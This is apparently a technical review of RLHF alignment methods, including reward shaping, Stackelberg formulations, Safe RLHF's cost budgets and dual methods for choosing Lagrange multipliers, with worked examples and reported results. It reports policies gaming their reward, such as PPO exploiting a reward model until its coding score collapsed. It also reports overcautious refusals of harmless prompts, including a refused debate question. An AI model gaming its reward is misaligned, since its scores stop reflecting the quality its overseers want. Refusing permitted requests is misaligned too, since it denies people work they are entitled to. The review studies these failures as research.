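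In further runs, changes to the reward model could also prevent the collapse. Widening the hidden layers to 256 units largely eliminated it, and training on all past data brought the policy close to the peak. Keeping only the latest 500 responses did not reliably help. A developer may therefore be able to avoid much of the problem without changing the policy's gradient.

The exact derivation assumes the reward model's loss is strongly convex, so that the refit has a unique solution that changes smoothly. The loss failed this condition at all 81 checkpoints that Gauthier and colleagues examined. The relaxed correction still pointed in nearly the same direction as the inverse-Hessian version, with an average cosine similarity of 0.956.

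### The language-model experiment

For the language-model test, Gauthier and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B for 500 rounds with one prompt each. In every round, the policy wrote eight short candidates and trained on the one with the highest score, with or without an FPO correction. The reward model was a smaller pretrained network, and they updated only its final layer. A frozen copy of Llama-3.2-1B supplied the preferences in place of people.

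Another model, Qwen3.5-9B, then compared the trained policies' answers to the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed FPO against standard training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead FPO against standard training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| Relaxed FPO against lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

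The lookahead result is the relevant one for practice, but the evidence for it is weak. The reported p-value is 0.029 in a one-sided test, or 0.057 in a two-sided test, and the training used a single random seed. General knowledge did not decline, as all three policies scored about 49% on the MMLU benchmark.

Relaxed FPO had a larger advantage, but it used the frozen model's ratings of all eight candidates, while standard training used that model only to label the chosen one. The ratings were based on the probability the frozen model assigned to each response. Since the policy started as the same model, the correction may have worked partly by keeping the policy close to its starting point, as a KL penalty does. Gauthier and colleagues did not compare the trained policies with the starting model or with a policy trained on the frozen model's favorite candidate.

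Some of the gain may also come from cautious answers, since the judge's instructions penalize confident errors. In the published examples, relaxed FPO gives no answer when asked what percentage of the brain people use or whether vaccines alter DNA.

### A reward provider that exaggerates on purpose

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, return the first move to the reward but change what the leader is trying to achieve. Their leader is a reward provider who knows the user's utility r_U and wants the policy's responses to score well on it. The provider may give the policy a different reward r, as long as

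0 ≤ r(x,y) ≤ B for every response.

In the paper's example, the reference policy gives a slanted answer to a political question 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values the slanted answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2. With β = 1, training on these values raises the neutral answer's probability only to 23%, for an average utility of 1.23. If the provider reports 0 and 3 instead, the probability rises to 69% and the average utility to 1.69.

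The best exaggeration has a simple form. From the closed-form policy, raising the reported reward of one response changes the user's average utility at the rate

π(y|x) · (r_U(x,y) − average utility)/β.

This is positive for responses better than the current average and negative for worse ones. The provider should therefore report B for every response above a threshold and 0 for those below it. At the solution, the threshold equals the resulting policy's average utility, so it differs between prompts. Wang and colleagues estimate it from sampled responses and replace the sharp step with a smooth curve, because with a sharp step, a small scoring error near the threshold could change a reward from 0 to B.

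### What the bound B limits

Under the closed-form policy, a reward between 0 and B can change the odds between two responses by a factor of at most exp(B/β), which is about 20 when B = 3 and β = 1. This range of rewards also keeps the KL divergence from the reference policy at or below B/β. When a method applies the reward at every token, Wang and colleagues prove a KL bound of TB/β, where T is the maximum number of tokens.

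This curbs reward hacking, in which a policy gets high scores without the intended quality. Suppose the reward model mistakenly rates a nonsensical response 20 points above a good one. Without a bound, training with β = 1 multiplies the odds of the nonsense by nearly 500 million. With B = 3, it multiplies them by at most about 20, so a response that was very rare under the reference policy remains rare. The bound does not correct the reward model's mistake, and it limits how much a rare but excellent response can gain.

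Wang and colleagues tested simple caps on the reward in a method that uses a reward model to choose each token as a language model writes, without changing the language model's weights. As they increased the strength of the reward on Qwen3-8B, the average score rose, but the share of responses that GPT-4 judged at least as good as the untrained model's fell below 40%. Capping the reward at 2 per token prevented this decline. Other methods give no further credit for scores above a threshold.

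A cap alone also gives good and excellent responses the same reward if both score above it. In a test with a different decoding method, the average reward was 2.96 with simple capping, 3.10 without a cap, and 3.37 with the threshold-based reward.

The threshold-based method had the highest average reward in all the main comparisons. On the token-by-token method, for example, it raised the average from 3.23 to 3.33 with Qwen and from 1.87 to 2.04 with Llama on the same dataset. GPT-4 judged its responses at least as good as those from the unshaped reward 66.8% of the time on average. This percentage counts ties as successes, so two identical methods would also score above 50%.

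An honest reward with a smaller KL weight can do at least as well as an exaggerated one. In the political example, the honest reward with β = 1/3 gives exactly the same policy as the exaggerated one with β = 1. More generally, for any average KL divergence from the reference policy, an honest reward with a suitable β gives the highest possible average utility. The threshold reward is optimal under a different constraint, which limits how much the odds between any two responses can change. Its practical value depends on whether that constraint controls reward hacking better than a limit on KL divergence does.

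### Games between two policies

*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) makes both players policies. The leader writes an answer, and the follower reads it and tries to write one that people would prefer. The method uses an estimate of how often people prefer one answer to another instead of a reward model, so it can handle cyclic preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A.

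Suppose 40% of people rank three answers A, B, C, another 35% rank them B, C, A, and 25% rank them C, A, B. Then most people prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A, so the follower can beat any answer the leader writes. When each answer faces its strongest rival, A wins 40% of the time, B wins 35% and C wins 25%. The leader therefore writes A, and the follower replies with C.

Nash methods, in which both policies choose at the same time, would mix the answers in proportions of 50%, 20% and 30%. The leader has no reason to mix because the follower sees its actual answer.

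Repeating the follower's step also helps a user whose taste differs from the majority's. If the three groups are equally large, three independent draws from the Nash policy include a given user's favorite 70% of the time. One answer from the leader and two successive revisions include it every time, because each revision moves to the next answer in the circle.

Pásztor and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to act as both leader and follower. Under the preference model used in training, the leader's answers tied with those of a Nash method. The follower's revisions beat the leader's answers 60.5% of the time and the Nash method's answers 59.4% of the time, but they required generating a second response. In an 8-billion-parameter version, the follower had a length-corrected win rate of 44.6% on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, compared with 35.0% for the leader. The follower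 was less accurate at following checkable instructions, scoring 61.9% to the leader's 71.7%.

Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, use the same order of play to find errors in a group of preference models. The follower sees the leader's answer and writes an alternative for which the models' predictions vary as much as possible. The leader tries to write answers for which no alternative makes the models disagree much. Developers can then ask people to label the pairs on which the models disagree most.

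Suppose two preference models give A a 90% and a 10% chance of beating B. At least one must be badly wrong, so a human label would be useful. If both give A a 90% chance but most people prefer B, the method finds no disagreement and misses the error. In small experiments with a synthetic judge in place of people, Formenti and colleagues found that training the two policies increased the share of pairs on which the models disagreed strongly and their average prediction favored the wrong option.

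The table compares the different orders of play.

| Formulation | Leader | Follower | What the leader anticipates | Failure it aims to prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARL | Reward model | Policy | How the policy, and therefore the comparisons, will change with the reward | A reward that fits old behavior but not the behavior it produces |
| *STA-RLHF*; Gauthier and colleagues | Policy | Reward model | How refitting to its responses will change their scores | Alignment collapse |
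| Wang and colleagues | Reward provider | Policy | How far the policy will move from the reference policy | Unwanted habits of the reference policy that survive training; B limits reward hacking |
| Pásztor and colleagues | Policy that answers first | Policy that revises the answer | The strongest reply to its answer | Dependence on a single score when preferences run in a circle |
| Formenti and colleagues | Policy that avoids disagreement | Policy that seeks disagreement | The most disputed alternative to its answer | Undetected errors in preference models |

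## A safety budget on the policy: Safe RLHF

The formulations so far train the policy on a single measure of what people want. That works poorly for a request like "Can you help me figure out how to be a serial killer?", an example from Dai and colleagues. One response refuses, and another gives organized advice. To pick the better one, a labeler has to decide how much harm to accept for a given amount of help, and labelers will disagree about that.

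Safe RLHF asks about help and harm separately and combines the answers only when it trains the policy.

### Separate labels for help and harm

Labelers first mark each response as safe or unsafe. A response counts as safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories, such as hate speech, privacy violations and self-harm. The labelers then compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harm. In the example, they rate the advice as more helpful and the refusal as less harmful, without having to weigh helpfulness against harm.

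Dai and colleagues also asked labelers for a single overall preference between responses from the first round of the project. Labelers agreed with each other 61.65% of the time on overall preference, 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, where random choices would agree 50% of the time. Asking separate questions raised agreement, but the labels remained noisy even though the labelers had passed a test requiring 90% agreement with the researchers' answers. About 70 of 200 candidates passed.

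### A cost model with a meaningful zero

The reward model learns from the helpfulness comparisons with the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The cost model also uses the safety labels, which fix its zero point. Let y₊ be the more harmful response in a pair and y₋ the less harmful one, and let s be +1 for a response marked unsafe and −1 for one marked safe. The cost model minimizes

−E[ log σ(c(x,y₊) − c(x,y₋)) ] − E[ log σ(s₊ c(x,y₊)) + log σ(s₋ c(x,y₋)) ].

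The first term is the comparison loss. The second is a classification loss that pushes unsafe responses above zero and safe ones below it.

Suppose labelers mark y₊ unsafe and y₋ safe. Costs of 2 for y₊ and −2 for y₋ give a comparison loss of 0.02. Costs of 7 and 3 give the same comparison loss because the difference is still 4. The classification loss is 0.25 for the first pair but 3.05 for the second, because the positive cost of 3 wrongly classifies y₋ as unsafe.

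Dai and colleagues interpret the second term as a Bradley–Terry comparison with an imaginary response on the boundary of safety, where the cost is zero. Marking a response unsafe then means ranking it as more harmful than the imaginary one, and σ(c) is the predicted probability that a labeler will mark it unsafe. For a cost of 3, that probability is 95%.

The extra labels greatly improved the cost model. On first-round data, a model trained on comparisons alone ranked 69.5% of test pairs correctly, but the sign of its score matched the safety label only 55.4% of the time. Adding the classification terms raised these figures to 74.47% and 95.62%. The comparisons also matter. When Dai and colleagues used the output of an ordinary safety classifier as the cost, training reduced harm much less, probably because a classifier learns whether a response is safe but gets little information about which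 of two unsafe responses is worse.

### From every response to an average

The constraint that Dai and colleagues wanted was

c(x,y) ≤ 0 for every prompt x and every response y the policy might give.

Reinforcement learning has no straightforward way to guarantee that every response is safe, since a language model can produce an enormous number of responses and training samples only a few. Safe RLHF therefore replaces that requirement with a limit on the average cost, E[c(x,y)] ≤ d.

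Safe RLHF writes the budget with the opposite sign, so a budget of d = −3 appears as a constant of 3 added to the average cost. The paper's slides describe this constant as a way to "overshoot the constraint". If every response has a cost of either 6 or −6, a policy can meet a budget of 0 with half of its responses harmful. A budget of −3 reduces the allowed share to a quarter.

The link between the budget and the share of harmful responses depends on how the costs are distributed, and therefore on the cost model. If a new cost model doubled every score, a budget of 0 would allow the same policies as before, but a budget of −3 would be looser. Dai and colleagues retrained the cost model in every round, so the same budget of −3 may not have been equally strict in the second and third rounds.

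### Training the policy and the multiplier

Safe RLHF trains the policy using proximal policy optimization (PPO) with a Lagrange multiplier. Ordinary PPO estimates an advantage for each token the policy generates, which is how much better the outcome was than expected. It makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Dai and colleagues keep each update small by setting a limit of 10%, beyond which moving a token's probability further in the favored direction doesn't improve the training objective.

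Safe RLHF computes one advantage for reward and another for cost. For the current multiplier λ, it trains the policy on

(r − λc)/(1 + λ),

with a KL penalty of weight β toward the reference policy. It then compares a moving average of the cost with the budget and adjusts λ.

Dividing by 1 + λ keeps the score from growing as λ rises. It also changes the solution, because the KL penalty stays the same size while the other terms shrink. The best policy for a given λ becomes

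π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp( (r(x,y) − λ c(x,y)) / ((1 + λ)β) ).

However large λ gets, the exponent never goes beyond −c/β, so there is a limit to how far the multiplier can push the policy away from harm. In the earlier example with a full answer (reward 1, cost 1) and a refusal (both 0), a budget of 0.1 required λ = 3.2 when β = 1. With the division, the policy gives the full answer at least 27% of the time, and no multiplier meets that budget. Dai and colleagues used β = 0.1, for which the minimum is below 0.01%, so the limit probably did not matter in their experiments. It could matter to someone who copies the algorithm with a heavier KL penalty. (The formulas in the first version of the paper use half of β, so the printed strength of the penalty also differs between versions.)

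The multiplier follows the rule

log λ_new = log λ + αλ(E[c] − d),

where α is a step size. Working with the logarithm keeps λ positive. The more common rule, which OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, a guide to an open-source library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, gives for PPO, is

λ_new = max(λ + α(E[c] − d), 0).

In the rule of Dai and colleagues, the change in λ is roughly proportional to λ², so the multiplier changes much more slowly when it is small. Suppose the average cost stays 2 above the budget and α = 0.01, the value they used in the first round. Raising λ from 1 to 5 then takes about 40 updates, but raising it from 0.1 to 1 takes about 450. The common rule takes 45 updates for the second increase. The published curve for the first round covers only about 300 steps, so if the policy had become harmful late in training, a multiplier that had fallen near zero could not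 have risen enough in time.

### Three rounds on Alpaca-7B

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that followed instructions but gave many harmful answers, and ran the whole process three times, producing Beaver-v1, v2 and v3. In each round, they sampled three to six responses per prompt from the latest policy, collected new labels, trained new reward and cost models, and then trained the policy. Before the second and third rounds, researchers also attacked the current model (red-teaming) and added the successful attacks to the prompts.

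On the evaluation prompts, labelers judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses harmful, compared with 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. In head-to-head comparisons by people, Beaver-v3's Elo score was 363.86 points higher than Alpaca-7B's for helpfulness and 237.98 points higher for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, those gains correspond to beating Alpaca-7B about 89% and 80% of the time. With GPT-4 as the judge, the gain was smaller for helpfulness, at 244.91 points, and slightly larger for harmlessness, at 268.31.

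These figures measure the whole project rather than the constraint. The table lists some of what changed between rounds.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget on average cost | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Red-team prompts | 0 | 464 | 636 |
| Pairs in which both responses were unsafe | 44% | 21% | 6% |
| Cost model's accuracy on safety labels | 95.6% | 84.5% | 85.9% |
| Weight on imitating the Alpaca training examples | 8 | 2 | 1 |

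Each round also used the previous round's policy as its reference, so the KL penalty limited how far the policy moved within a round but not its total distance from Alpaca-7B.

The cost model became less accurate at recognizing unsafe responses after the first round, perhaps because the obvious cases had become rare. By the third round it misclassified about 14% of test responses. Labelers found 2.45% of the final policy's responses harmful, a rate too low for the cost model alone to have established, so this result depends on the human labels.

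The evaluation prompts also limit what we can conclude about ordinary use. Dai and colleagues wrote prompts for the 14 harm categories and combined them with prompts from public datasets and a tenth of the red-team prompts. Helpfulness on such a set is weak evidence of how well a model writes code or summarizes a report. Some refusals may be excessive. Beaver-v3 refused a request to explain the advantages of restricting access to education, which Beaver-v2 had answered. A student preparing for a debate might reasonably make that request.

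Labeling took about three weeks per round, including quality control, and policy training took 10 to 20 hours. The labels cost about $70,000 in total and the training equipment about $120,000.

### Fixed weights and adaptive multipliers

The simplest alternative to a budget is to train on r − νc with a fixed weight ν. Dai and colleagues tried seven weights: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. GPT-4 compared each trained policy with Alpaca-7B. Weights of 0.5 and below favored helpfulness at the expense of safety, and weights of 5 and above did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 improved both, but by less than Safe RLHF did.

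This experiment comes closest to isolating the effect of the adaptive multiplier, and the result is somewhat surprising. Under the conditions described in the first section, the best policy for a budget is also the best policy for one particular fixed weight, as in the two-response example. An adaptive multiplier saves a developer from finding that weight, but in theory it shouldn't reach a policy that no fixed weight can.

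Two features of the experiment could explain the gap. Dai and colleagues tested no weight between 2 and 5, where the best one may lie. The fixed-weight score, as printed, is also not divided by 1 + ν. With ν = λ = 2, it is therefore three times as large as the Safe RLHF score, while the KL penalty is the same. The two policies would then differ even though they weigh reward and cost in the same proportion.

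Training also stops before either method reaches its theoretical solution. For both methods, Dai and colleagues compared checkpoints from each run, using a small human evaluation and a separate pair of reward and cost models, and picked one that had improved without starting to exploit the scores. This makes the comparison fairer, but it is still between good stopping points on two training paths, and a multiplier that changes during training may simply lead to a better one.

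A separate baseline, which used PPO with the single overall preferences described earlier, made the model considerably more helpful but improved safety much less than Safe RLHF did. Because the baseline differed from Safe RLHF in both its labels and its training objective, this comparison cannot isolate the effect of the constraint.

### Safe RLHF with images

*Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to models that take both images and text. Labeling was harder because labelers looked at different parts of an image and reached different conclusions about safety. The dataset therefore grades harm as minor, moderate or severe instead of using only a safe/unsafe label.

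Learning the cost also took more data than learning the reward. With 5,000 comparisons, the reward model ranked 82.2% of pairs correctly and the cost model only 54.5%, barely better than chance. With 30,000, these accuracies rose to 86.3% and 80.4%, and the sign of the cost matched the safety label 89.7% of the time.

Training could also collapse without an upper limit on the multiplier λ, so Ji and colleagues capped it. In their published run, the starting model was over budget and λ quickly rose to the cap. It stayed there for a while, then oscillated as the cost moved around the threshold, and finally fell to zero. While λ is at the cap, the method is the same as training with a fixed weight.

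A final multiplier of zero means that the budget no longer reduces the policy's reward. Either optimizing for reward had stopped making this policy more harmful, or training ended before it could push the policy over the budget again.

Ji and colleagues report that the method improved safety by 34.2% and helpfulness by 34.3%. GPT-4o compared each trained model's responses with those of the original model, and the percentages appear to be relative increases over the baseline win rate of 50%, so a win rate of 67% counts as a gain of 34%. They do not measure reductions in the share of harmful responses. Averaged over the three models and five benchmarks in the main results, the win rates were 68% for safety and 72% for helpfulness.

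Training on safety alone often made a model safer than Safe RLHF-V did. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, DPO on the safety labels had a higher safety win rate than Safe RLHF-V on all five benchmarks. On the dataset's own test prompts, PPO with only the safety objective reached 96%, compared with 58% for Safe RLHF-V. Safe RLHF-V maximizes helpfulness within a safety budget, so a lower safety score is not in itself a failure. The 58% is a win rate against another model, so it does not show whether the policy met its budget.

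Ji and colleagues also repeated the comparison with fixed weights, using Qwen2-VL-7B. Fixed weights worked best in a middle range and did worse on either side, producing gibberish at the extremes. With an adaptive multiplier, both win rates stayed around 70% regardless of λ's starting value. They write that a fixed weight can hardly do well on both measures unless it is carefully chosen. This fits the theory, in which the adaptive method helps mainly by finding the weight.

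That advantage is only partial, because the adaptive method also has settings to choose. According to OmniSafe, a large initial multiplier or learning rate can lead to low reward, while small ones can lead to constraint violations. The experiment with Qwen2-VL-7B suggests that the multiplier's starting value need not matter much, but that experiment relied on a cap, which is another setting to choose.

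### Later research and large developers

Safe RLHF remains a common starting point for academic work. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) treats it as one of a family of methods that train a policy and multipliers together. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the reward and cost models released with Safe RLHF to test a new algorithm on a language model with only 70 million parameters.

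Other researchers keep the budget but enforce it differently. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) applies the tradeoff between reward and cost as the language model generates text, without changing its weights. It also describes SafeDPO, which solves the constrained problem with supervised learning instead of reinforcement learning. *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (2026) works directly from preference pairs and maximizes one objective while keeping the others above adjustable minimums.

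Meta researchers tested explicit constraints in *The Perfect Blend* (Xu, Helenowski and colleagues, 2024), training the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.0 base model with Constrained Generative Policy Optimization (CGPO). CGPO requires every response to satisfy all the constraints for its type of prompt. Programs or language models, called judges, check each response for problems such as wrong math answers, failed code tests, factual errors, safety violations and unnecessary refusals.

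CGPO has no multiplier, partly because Xu and colleagues wanted to avoid tuning one for every constraint. In its policy-gradient version, the reward is the estimated probability that a response beats a baseline response to the same prompt, so it lies between 0 and 1. A response that fails any judge gets a reward of 0. Suppose a harmful answer would score 0.9 and a refusal 0.3. The harmful answer fails the safety check and scores 0, so the refusal scores higher, and nobody has to choose or learn a weight large enough to outweigh the difference of 0.6. This works as long as the policy can find a response that passes every judge.

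They tested two other versions. One fine-tunes the model on the highest-scoring response that passes the judges, and the other applies DPO to pairs of passing and failing responses. The table shows how often each model responded unsafely to adversarial prompts and how often it refused harmless ones.

| Training method | Unsafe responses | False refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 3% | 18% |
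| DPO | 2% | 17% |
| PPO | 3% | 12% |
| CGPO, policy gradient | 5% | 4% |
| CGPO, best passing response | 2% | 12% |
| CGPO, online DPO | 1% | 24% |

The version that refused the fewest harmless prompts gave the most unsafe responses, while the one that refused the most gave the fewest. Only the version that trains on the best passing response did at least as well as both PPO and DPO on both measures, and it led PPO by just one percentage point. Formally requiring every response to be safe did not produce a policy that always responded safely, and the tradeoff between safety and false refusals remained.

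The evidence for the constraints is much stronger in programming. PPO exploited the reward model so badly that its score on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, fell to 0.6% with no worked examples in the prompt. The policy-gradient version of CGPO scored 76%. PPO used a different reward model, so this comparison alone does not isolate the judges' effect. But when Xu and colleagues removed all the judges and changed nothing else, CGPO's scores on these coding tests also declined sharply after about 180 training steps. They did not report the same experiment for safety.

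The experiment used mostly public data and started from a base model. It shows that training with explicit constraints is feasible at 70 billion parameters, but it does not show that Meta or any other large developer trains its released models this way.

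## What a threshold costs: multipliers and dual methods

Safe RLHF searches for the multiplier λ while it trains the policy. For a policy that answers in one step, there is a formula for the best policy at every λ, so a developer can instead find λ before training and work out how much reward the policy will lose by staying within a given budget.

### The price of a budget

As the first section showed, the best policy for a fixed λ is

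π_λ(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp((r(x,y) − λc(x,y))/β) / Z_λ(x),

where Z_λ(x) again makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting π_λ into the Lagrangian leaves a function of λ alone, the dual function:

D(λ) = β E[log Z_λ(x)] + λd,

where the average runs over prompts. Its slope is d − E[c], with the cost measured under π_λ. Its second derivative is the variance of the cost among responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts and divided by β. A variance is never negative, so D is convex and simple gradient steps find its lowest point. The slope there is zero, which means that π_λ spends exactly its budget. If D already slopes upward at λ = 0, the unrestricted policy is within budget and λ stays at zero.

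Under the Slater condition, the minimum of D over λ ≥ 0 equals the best objective that any policy can achieve within the budget. The λ at that minimum is the rate at which the best objective falls as the budget d is lowered. Lowering d by a small amount δ lowers D by λδ at every λ. The minimum also shifts to a different λ, but D is flat there, so the shift has no first-order effect.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses: a full answer with reward 2 and cost 1, a partial answer with reward 1.5 and cost 0, and a refusal with reward 0 and cost −1. The reference policy gives each a probability of one third, and β = 1. The dual function is then

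D(λ) = log[(exp(2 − λ) + exp(1.5) + exp(λ))/3] + λd.

The table gives the best policy for several budgets. The objective in the last column is the mean reward minus the KL divergence.

| Budget d | λ | Full answer | Partial answer | Refusal | Mean reward | KL | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 or more | 0 | 57% | 35% | 8% | 1.67 | 0.21 | 1.46 |
| 0.25 | 0.53 | 41% | 43% | 16% | 1.46 | 0.07 | 1.39 |
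| 0 | 1 | 27% | 45% | 27% | 1.23 | 0.03 | 1.20 |
| −0.25 | 1.47 | 16% | 43% | 41% | 0.96 | 0.07 | 0.89 |

Each quarter-point tightening of the safety budget d lowers the objective more than the one before. The drop is 0.07 from d = 0.50 to 0.25, 0.19 from 0.25 to 0, and 0.31 from 0 to −0.25. The multiplier is 2.8 at d = −0.75 and about 4.5 at d = −0.95. At d = −1 only constant refusal meets the budget, and below −1 no policy does.

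The multiplier λ measures how fast the whole objective falls as the budget d tightens, which can be quite different from how fast the reward falls. Just below d = 0.50, λ is close to zero, yet the mean reward already falls by about 0.8 per point of cost. The objective hardly changes because the tighter budget also brings the policy closer to the reference policy, which reduces the KL penalty. At d = −0.25, λ overstates the loss of reward: it is 1.47, but the reward falls by only 1.1 per point. For a developer who treats the KL penalty merely as a safeguard, λ is therefore not a reliable measure of the helpfulness lost to a tighter budget.

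The KL penalty also causes many of the refusals in the table. With β = 0.1 and a budget of 0, the best policy gives the partial answer 99% of the time and earns 1.49, compared with 1.23 when β = 1. The heavier penalty keeps the policy near an even split, so the policy has to offset its full answers with refusals.

### Why alternating updates can circle

Minimizing D is easy when π_λ can be evaluated exactly. Primal-dual methods such as Safe RLHF only approximate π_λ between updates to λ, so the policy and λ can oscillate around the solution instead of converging to it.

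When the policy is over budget, λ rises until the cost comes back down to the budget. By then λ is too high, so the policy keeps getting safer after it already complies. Then λ falls until the cost climbs back to the budget, by which time λ is too low.

The two-response example from the first section shows what damps the cycle. With a budget of 0.5, its solution is λ = 1 and an even split between the responses. Let the policy's log-odds and λ take gradient steps of size η at the same time. Near the solution, each step multiplies the squared distance from it by

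1 − ηβ/4 + η²/16,

averaged over a full circle. The KL penalty shrinks the circle through the term with β, and the finite step size widens it through the last term. The pair converges only if η is below 4β. With β = 0.1 and η = 0.1, a full circle takes about 250 steps and ends up about a fifth smaller than the one before. With η = 0.5 the circles grow, and without a KL penalty they grow at any step size.

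Retraining the policy fully after each change in λ removes the circling, because λ then follows the slope of a convex function. Constrained DPO (C-DPO), which Liu, Sun and Zheng proposed in 2024, works this way. It first trains a reward model and a cost model. For each value of λ, it then uses them to relabel pairs of responses according to r − λc, runs DPO on the new labels, measures the cost of the resulting policy and updates λ. Each update requires a full training run.

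### Solving for the multiplier first

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, avoid the repeated runs. The slope of D depends on the mean cost of π_λ, which they estimate without training π_λ. They sample responses from the reference policy once, score them for reward and cost, and average the costs with weights proportional to exp((r − λc)/β). Trying another λ, β or budget changes only the weights. Once λ is known, one ordinary training run on r − λc produces the final policy.

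Huang and colleagues also point out that C-DPO, as published, lets λ become negative. In the three-response example, the unrestricted policy already meets a budget of 0.6, but a search that allows negative values would settle at λ = −0.28. Training would then reward harm until the policy had used up its budget, and the share of full answers would rise from 57% to 65%.

They set the budget relative to the reference policy, requiring the new policy's mean cost to be lower by at least a margin b, so d = E_ref[c] − b. (Their safety score is the cost with its sign reversed.) Comparisons leave a constant undetermined for each prompt, but it cancels in the margin because both policies answer the same prompts. Comparisons alone are therefore enough, though a policy can meet the margin and still be very harmful if the reference policy was bad.

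The method comes in two versions. MoCAN uses existing reward and cost models. After finding λ, it samples a preference label for each pair of responses from the Bradley–Terry probabilities implied by r − λc, then runs DPO on the labeled pairs. PeCAN instead trains two policies with DPO, one on helpfulness comparisons and the other on safety comparisons, and uses their log-probability ratios to the reference policy in place of reward and cost scores. The safety policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is the baseline for the margin. A third DPO run then produces the final policy.

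Huang and colleagues tested both on the reproduced Alpaca-7B model, with the reward and cost models released from the first round of Safe RLHF. They used 1,000 prompts, with 128 responses each, to compute λ for eight margins. They then trained a policy with MoCAN for each λ and compared the predicted gain in safety score with the measured gain.

| λ | Predicted margin | Measured margin (95% interval) |
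|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −1.42 | −1.48 to −0.90 |
| 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.67 |
| 0.50 | 1.20 | 1.24 to 1.91 |
| 0.75 | 2.82 | 2.49 to 3.07 |
| 0.90 | 3.47 | 3.61 to 4.14 |
| 1.13 | 4.24 | 3.89 to 4.38 |
| 1.25 | 4.54 | 4.10 to 4.67 |
| 2.00 | 5.39 | 5.00 to 5.39 |

Six of the eight predictions fall within the interval, and in the other two cases the policy was safer than predicted. With λ = 0.10 the trained policy was more harmful than the one it started from, as were the policies with positive budgets in the three-response example. Further gains in safety also required larger increases in λ. Raising λ from 0.50 to 0.75 added 1.6 points to the predicted margin, while raising it from 1.25 to 2.00 added only 0.85.

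The same cost model guided the training and measured the result, so this experiment shows that the optimization produces the predicted score, but not that people would find the responses safer. In a separate comparison judged by GPT-4 Turbo, MoCAN was the safest method at any level of helpfulness, ahead of DPO and the first Safe RLHF model. PeCAN did slightly worse, which Huang and colleagues attribute to log-probabilities being an imperfect measure of people's preferences.

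The estimate of λ stabilized at about 600 prompts, but it was too high with fewer than about 100 responses per prompt, especially for large margins. One would expect this because, with β = 0.1, a one-point lead in r − λc multiplies a response's weight by about 22,000, so the estimate for each prompt depends mostly on its few highest-scoring samples. The best safe responses are often missing from a small sample, and a larger λ has to compensate.

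Huang and colleagues prove that the loss in the objective is proportional to the reward model's error, and the excess harm to the cost model's error, if the true best policy also meets the budget according to the learned cost model. They measure both errors on responses from the reference policy, and the constants of proportionality grow as the trained policy moves away from it. A cost model that looks accurate on ordinary responses may therefore give little protection against a policy that has learned to write unusual ones.

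Training took about 15 hours per model on one 48-gigabyte GPU. Huang and colleagues claim this is at least 25% less time than earlier constrained methods took, but they compare it with reported or estimated times for other hardware and datasets.

### When a network cannot match the formula

The one-shot method finds the right λ for a policy that can represent any distribution over responses, but a network may need a different one. Suppose that in the three-response example the network can shift probability between the full answer and the refusal but always gives the partial answer a third of the time. For a budget of 0.25, the formula gives λ = 0.53. A network trained with that multiplier has a mean cost of 0.29, which is over budget, and it would need λ = 0.61. For a budget of −0.25, the formula gives λ = 1.47. The network's mean cost is then −0.29, and λ = 1.39 would have been enough to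 meet the budget.

*Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents CAID, a method that starts from the one-shot λ and corrects it using the policy's measured cost. In each round, CAID samples responses from the current policy, compares their average cost with the budget, adjusts λ and trains the policy again on r − λc. The paper calls this multi-shot alignment.

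Their theory describes the network's limits by a number ν. For every possible policy, the network must have some setting whose response probabilities differ from that policy's by at most ν in total, and whose KL divergence from the reference policy differs by at most ν. If no reward or safety score exceeds M in size, the lowest value of the network's own dual function exceeds the best objective the network can achieve within the budget by at most

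(M + β + Mλ)ν,

where λ is the multiplier for a slightly tighter budget. They also compare the trained policies with the ideal one. Both the one-shot and the multi-shot policy miss the ideal reward and the ideal cost by an amount of order √ν at most.

The case for iterating rests on the measurements, because these bounds give no reason to expect it to help. When the two multipliers are similar, the multi-shot bound on the error in cost is at least twice the one-shot bound. Both bounds are also loose. With M = 20, λ = 1, β = 0.1, ν = 0.01 and a standard deviation in cost of up to 5 among responses to the same prompt, the one-shot bound is about 14 points, which is more than any margin in the experiments.

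Zhang and colleagues used the same starting model, dataset and scoring models as Huang and colleagues. They ran both methods for four passes through the data. The multi-shot method updated λ between passes, using 600 prompts with 64 responses each. The table shows the average improvements in score over the starting model.

| Required safety margin | Safety, one-shot | Safety, multi-shot | Helpfulness, one-shot | Helpfulness, multi-shot |
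|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.35 | 3.47 | 7.33 | 9.27 |
| 4 | 1.88 | 3.47 | 7.48 | 9.27 |
| 5 | 2.29 | 5.76 | 7.25 | 9.77 |
| 6 | 5.23 | 6.15 | 8.43 | 8.85 |
| 7 | 6.50 | 7.14 | 6.93 | 8.63 |
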